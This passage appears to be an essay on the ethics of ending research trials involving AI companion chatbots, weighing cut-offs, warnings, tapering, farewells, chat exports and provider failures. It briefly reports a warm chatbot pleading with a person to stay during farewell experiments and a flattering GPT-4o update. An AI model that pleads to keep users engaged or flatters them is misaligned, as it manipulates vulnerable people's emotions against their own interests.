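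But even when the average is low, a few people may become much more attached than the rest. If a few very upset people accounted for the last-week rise in separation distress in the British trial, they may have felt something like what Soulmate's users felt. There is also little research on this. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes that existing studies of losing an AI companion mostly concern dedicated apps and social robots. None of the research on Replika, Soulmate or GPT-5 examined people who were randomly assigned a companion and knew from the start when it would end.

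The comparison is much closer for a trial that recruits people with an established companion and then changes or removes it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that about 17% of discussion in a Reddit community for people with AI partners was about model updates and loss. Researchers who cause such a loss should expect reactions like those on the Replika forum.

### Ways to end a trial

The simplest ending is an immediate cut-off. Xu and colleagues used one to protect the 12 international students in their study, whose chatbot played the part of their own belongings, such as a pair of boots or a penguin doll. The researchers ended access as soon as data collection finished, so nobody could go on confiding in a chatbot that the team had stopped monitoring. That is a good reason for a cut-off, but this chatbot followed a short script each evening, so it probably inspired less attachment than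 a warm chatbot that can discuss anything. The researchers also interviewed every student for an hour within a week, so the students were not left alone with any distress. Since everyone had the same ending, the study can't show whether the cut-off protected them.

Researchers should at least warn participants before cutting off access to a warmer chatbot. *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, found that people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an immersive AI interaction was about to end. The warning helped strongly attached people most. The Reddit data give weaker support. Poor communication made no clear difference to people's immediate reactions, though signs of depression may have grown faster over the next two weeks when communication was poor. A warning takes almost no effort, so the experiment is reason enough to give one.

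Researchers could reduce access gradually, for example from five chats a week to three and then one. This gives people time to replace the chats with something else, but it also lengthens their exposure to a chatbot that may be bad for them, and limiting access might make some people want it more. Doctors taper certain drugs because the body reacts badly to a sudden stop, but no one has shown that suddenly losing a chatbot has a similar effect.

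A team that tries gradual reduction should cut the number of chats without changing the chatbot's manner. Making a warm chatbot colder until the participant loses interest may be upsetting. Replika's users were distressed when a companion they could still talk to began rejecting them, and in the British trial, participants with the coldest chatbot most often felt worse after saying goodbye.

A planned farewell gives people a clear ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) draws on about 800 Reddit posts about losing AI companions. People who thought they could still get their companion back tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. This may be partly because less attached people accept a loss more easily. Even so, a farewell should make clear that the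 chatbot won't return. The paper also describes a design for a cloud-shaped companion with a built-in life cycle, so that users know from the start that it will end. A trial already has an end date, so the chatbot could mention it from the first week.

The farewell should be optional, as it was in the British trial, and researchers should test what the chatbot writes. A very warm chatbot might plead with the person to stay, as Jessie did in the farewell experiments, and a very cold one might make them feel snubbed. If the team has already collected its main results, it can give everyone a friendly, undemanding goodbye without biasing the comparison.

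Participants may also want a copy of their conversations. When the app Chai limited visible chat history to 14 days, users objected that they liked to return to old conversations. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) found that Replika users grieved when a system change wiped their shared history. But a copy can make it harder to let go. One person in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept loading saved conversations into a chatbot and losing the companion again, and described being unable to stop "this cyclical sequence of pain". *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that others who move a companion to a new platform wonder whether it is still the same one.

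These are reasons to warn participants who ask for a copy of their conversations, but not to refuse them. The conversations contain participants' own words, and the researchers will keep a copy. Participants could have several months to ask for theirs, so that nobody has to decide on the day the chatbot is taken away.

Letting participants keep the chatbot avoids the loss, at least for a while. If the trial used a commercial product, they can usually keep using it whether or not the researchers want them to, as some of Guingrich and Graziano's participants did with Replika. If the chatbot runs on the researchers' own servers, the researchers would have to keep paying for it and watching for emergencies. They might also give the most dependent participants more of what made them dependent. A short extension makes sense when a clinician thinks a sudden end would be dangerous, provided someone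 keeps monitoring the participant and sets a new end date.

Researchers should contact participants afterward, whichever ending they choose. In the Reddit data, several signs of distress rose right after a serious change and then eased, so a survey a month later would miss the worst days. A message within three days, a phone call after a week for anyone who is struggling, and a questionnaire after a month would catch both early distress and problems that develop more slowly. The questionnaire should also ask whether the person has found another AI companion.

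Researchers could find out which ending works best by assigning endings at random. It is uncertain whether a farewell, a gradual reduction or a simple warning is kindest, and each would be acceptable outside an experiment. A trial the size of the British one could test this at little extra cost.

### What brain implant trials suggest

Researchers who test brain implants have faced a harder version of this problem. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy the device, but doctors removed it. By contrast, people with retinal implants made by Second Sight kept their devices after the company stopped supporting them.

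The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of medical research ethics, requires researchers and sponsors to arrange for participants to keep receiving a treatment after a trial if they still need it and the trial has found it beneficial and reasonably safe. They must make this arrangement before the trial begins and explain it when they ask for consent. An ethics committee must approve any exceptions.

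A warm chatbot like the one in the British trial wouldn't meet this standard. It did not improve people's health on average, so there was no proven benefit to continue. Leggett's implant gave her information about her own brain that she couldn't get elsewhere, while a participant who misses a chatbot can find a similar one the same evening. Her wish to keep the implant was also good evidence that it helped her. A participant's wish to keep a warm chatbot is weaker evidence, because the trial may have been testing whether the chatbot creates that wish whether or not it helps.

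The analogy is much stronger for chatbots that treat an illness. If a therapy chatbot relieves someone's depression and no comparable care is available, the researchers have a duty like that of an implant team. They have less excuse for neglecting it, because keeping a chatbot running requires no surgery and should cost far less than maintaining an implant.

Even when participants have no claim to continued access, researchers should adopt the requirement to plan ahead. Leggett's distress came partly from discovering that the decision wasn't hers. Before people join a chatbot trial, researchers can tell them who will decide when access ends, and can set aside money for the phone calls afterward.

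### If the provider changes the model or fails

Researchers don't always control when a trial ends. Do and colleagues found that 15 of the 30 changes they studied had safety or regulatory reasons, 11 had commercial or organizational ones, and five came from ordinary product development (one had two reasons). Any of these could interrupt a study that uses a commercial chatbot. The company that runs the app may not control the change either. Janitor AI, for example, lost access to a model because of the supplier's terms.

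Kirk and colleagues used a downloadable model in the British trial, so no company could alter it partway through. The trial was under way when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. If the researchers had used ChatGPT, participants might have spent several days with that version, and the researchers might not have known why the results had changed. That risk is a strong reason to use a downloadable model in a trial about attachment, even if it is less capable than the best commercial ones.

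If a chatbot company goes bankrupt, participants' conversations may be among the assets it sells. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In November, TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* described the states' objections. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

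A sale like this might spare people from losing their companions, but it gives their private chats to a company they never chose. The attorneys general had good reason to object, since someone who told a character about an affair or a suicide attempt did so under the first company's terms. Deleting the chats would protect users' privacy but destroy the history that many of them value. The fairest solution would be to ask each user whether to transfer, export or delete their chats, and to transfer nothing if they don't answer.

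The same dispute could affect research participants. The Character.AI users who donated their chats to Stanford's researchers gave the university copies, but the company presumably kept the originals. A promise that the university will delete its data after five years doesn't cover them. Before a trial starts, researchers should get the provider to agree to store participants' chats separately, delete them on a fixed date and never sell them. Since a bankrupt company may not keep its promises, researchers should also have the provider store as little as possible, and tell participants about the remaining risk.

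If a provider changes a model without warning, the provider is to blame, but the researchers are still responsible for the participants because they invited them into the trial. If the chatbot changes or disappears, the team should contact all participants within a day, tell them that nothing they did caused it, and pay them in full. This requires keeping contact details outside the app. It may also be possible to preserve part of what people had. When the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, ran out of money, it released software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working.

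A company that helps run the trial should take on more of the duty. It can promise to keep the same model available until the last participant has finished, and before the first participant starts, it can pay into a separate fund for follow-up. The fund should be in the university's name so that the money is still available if the company fails.
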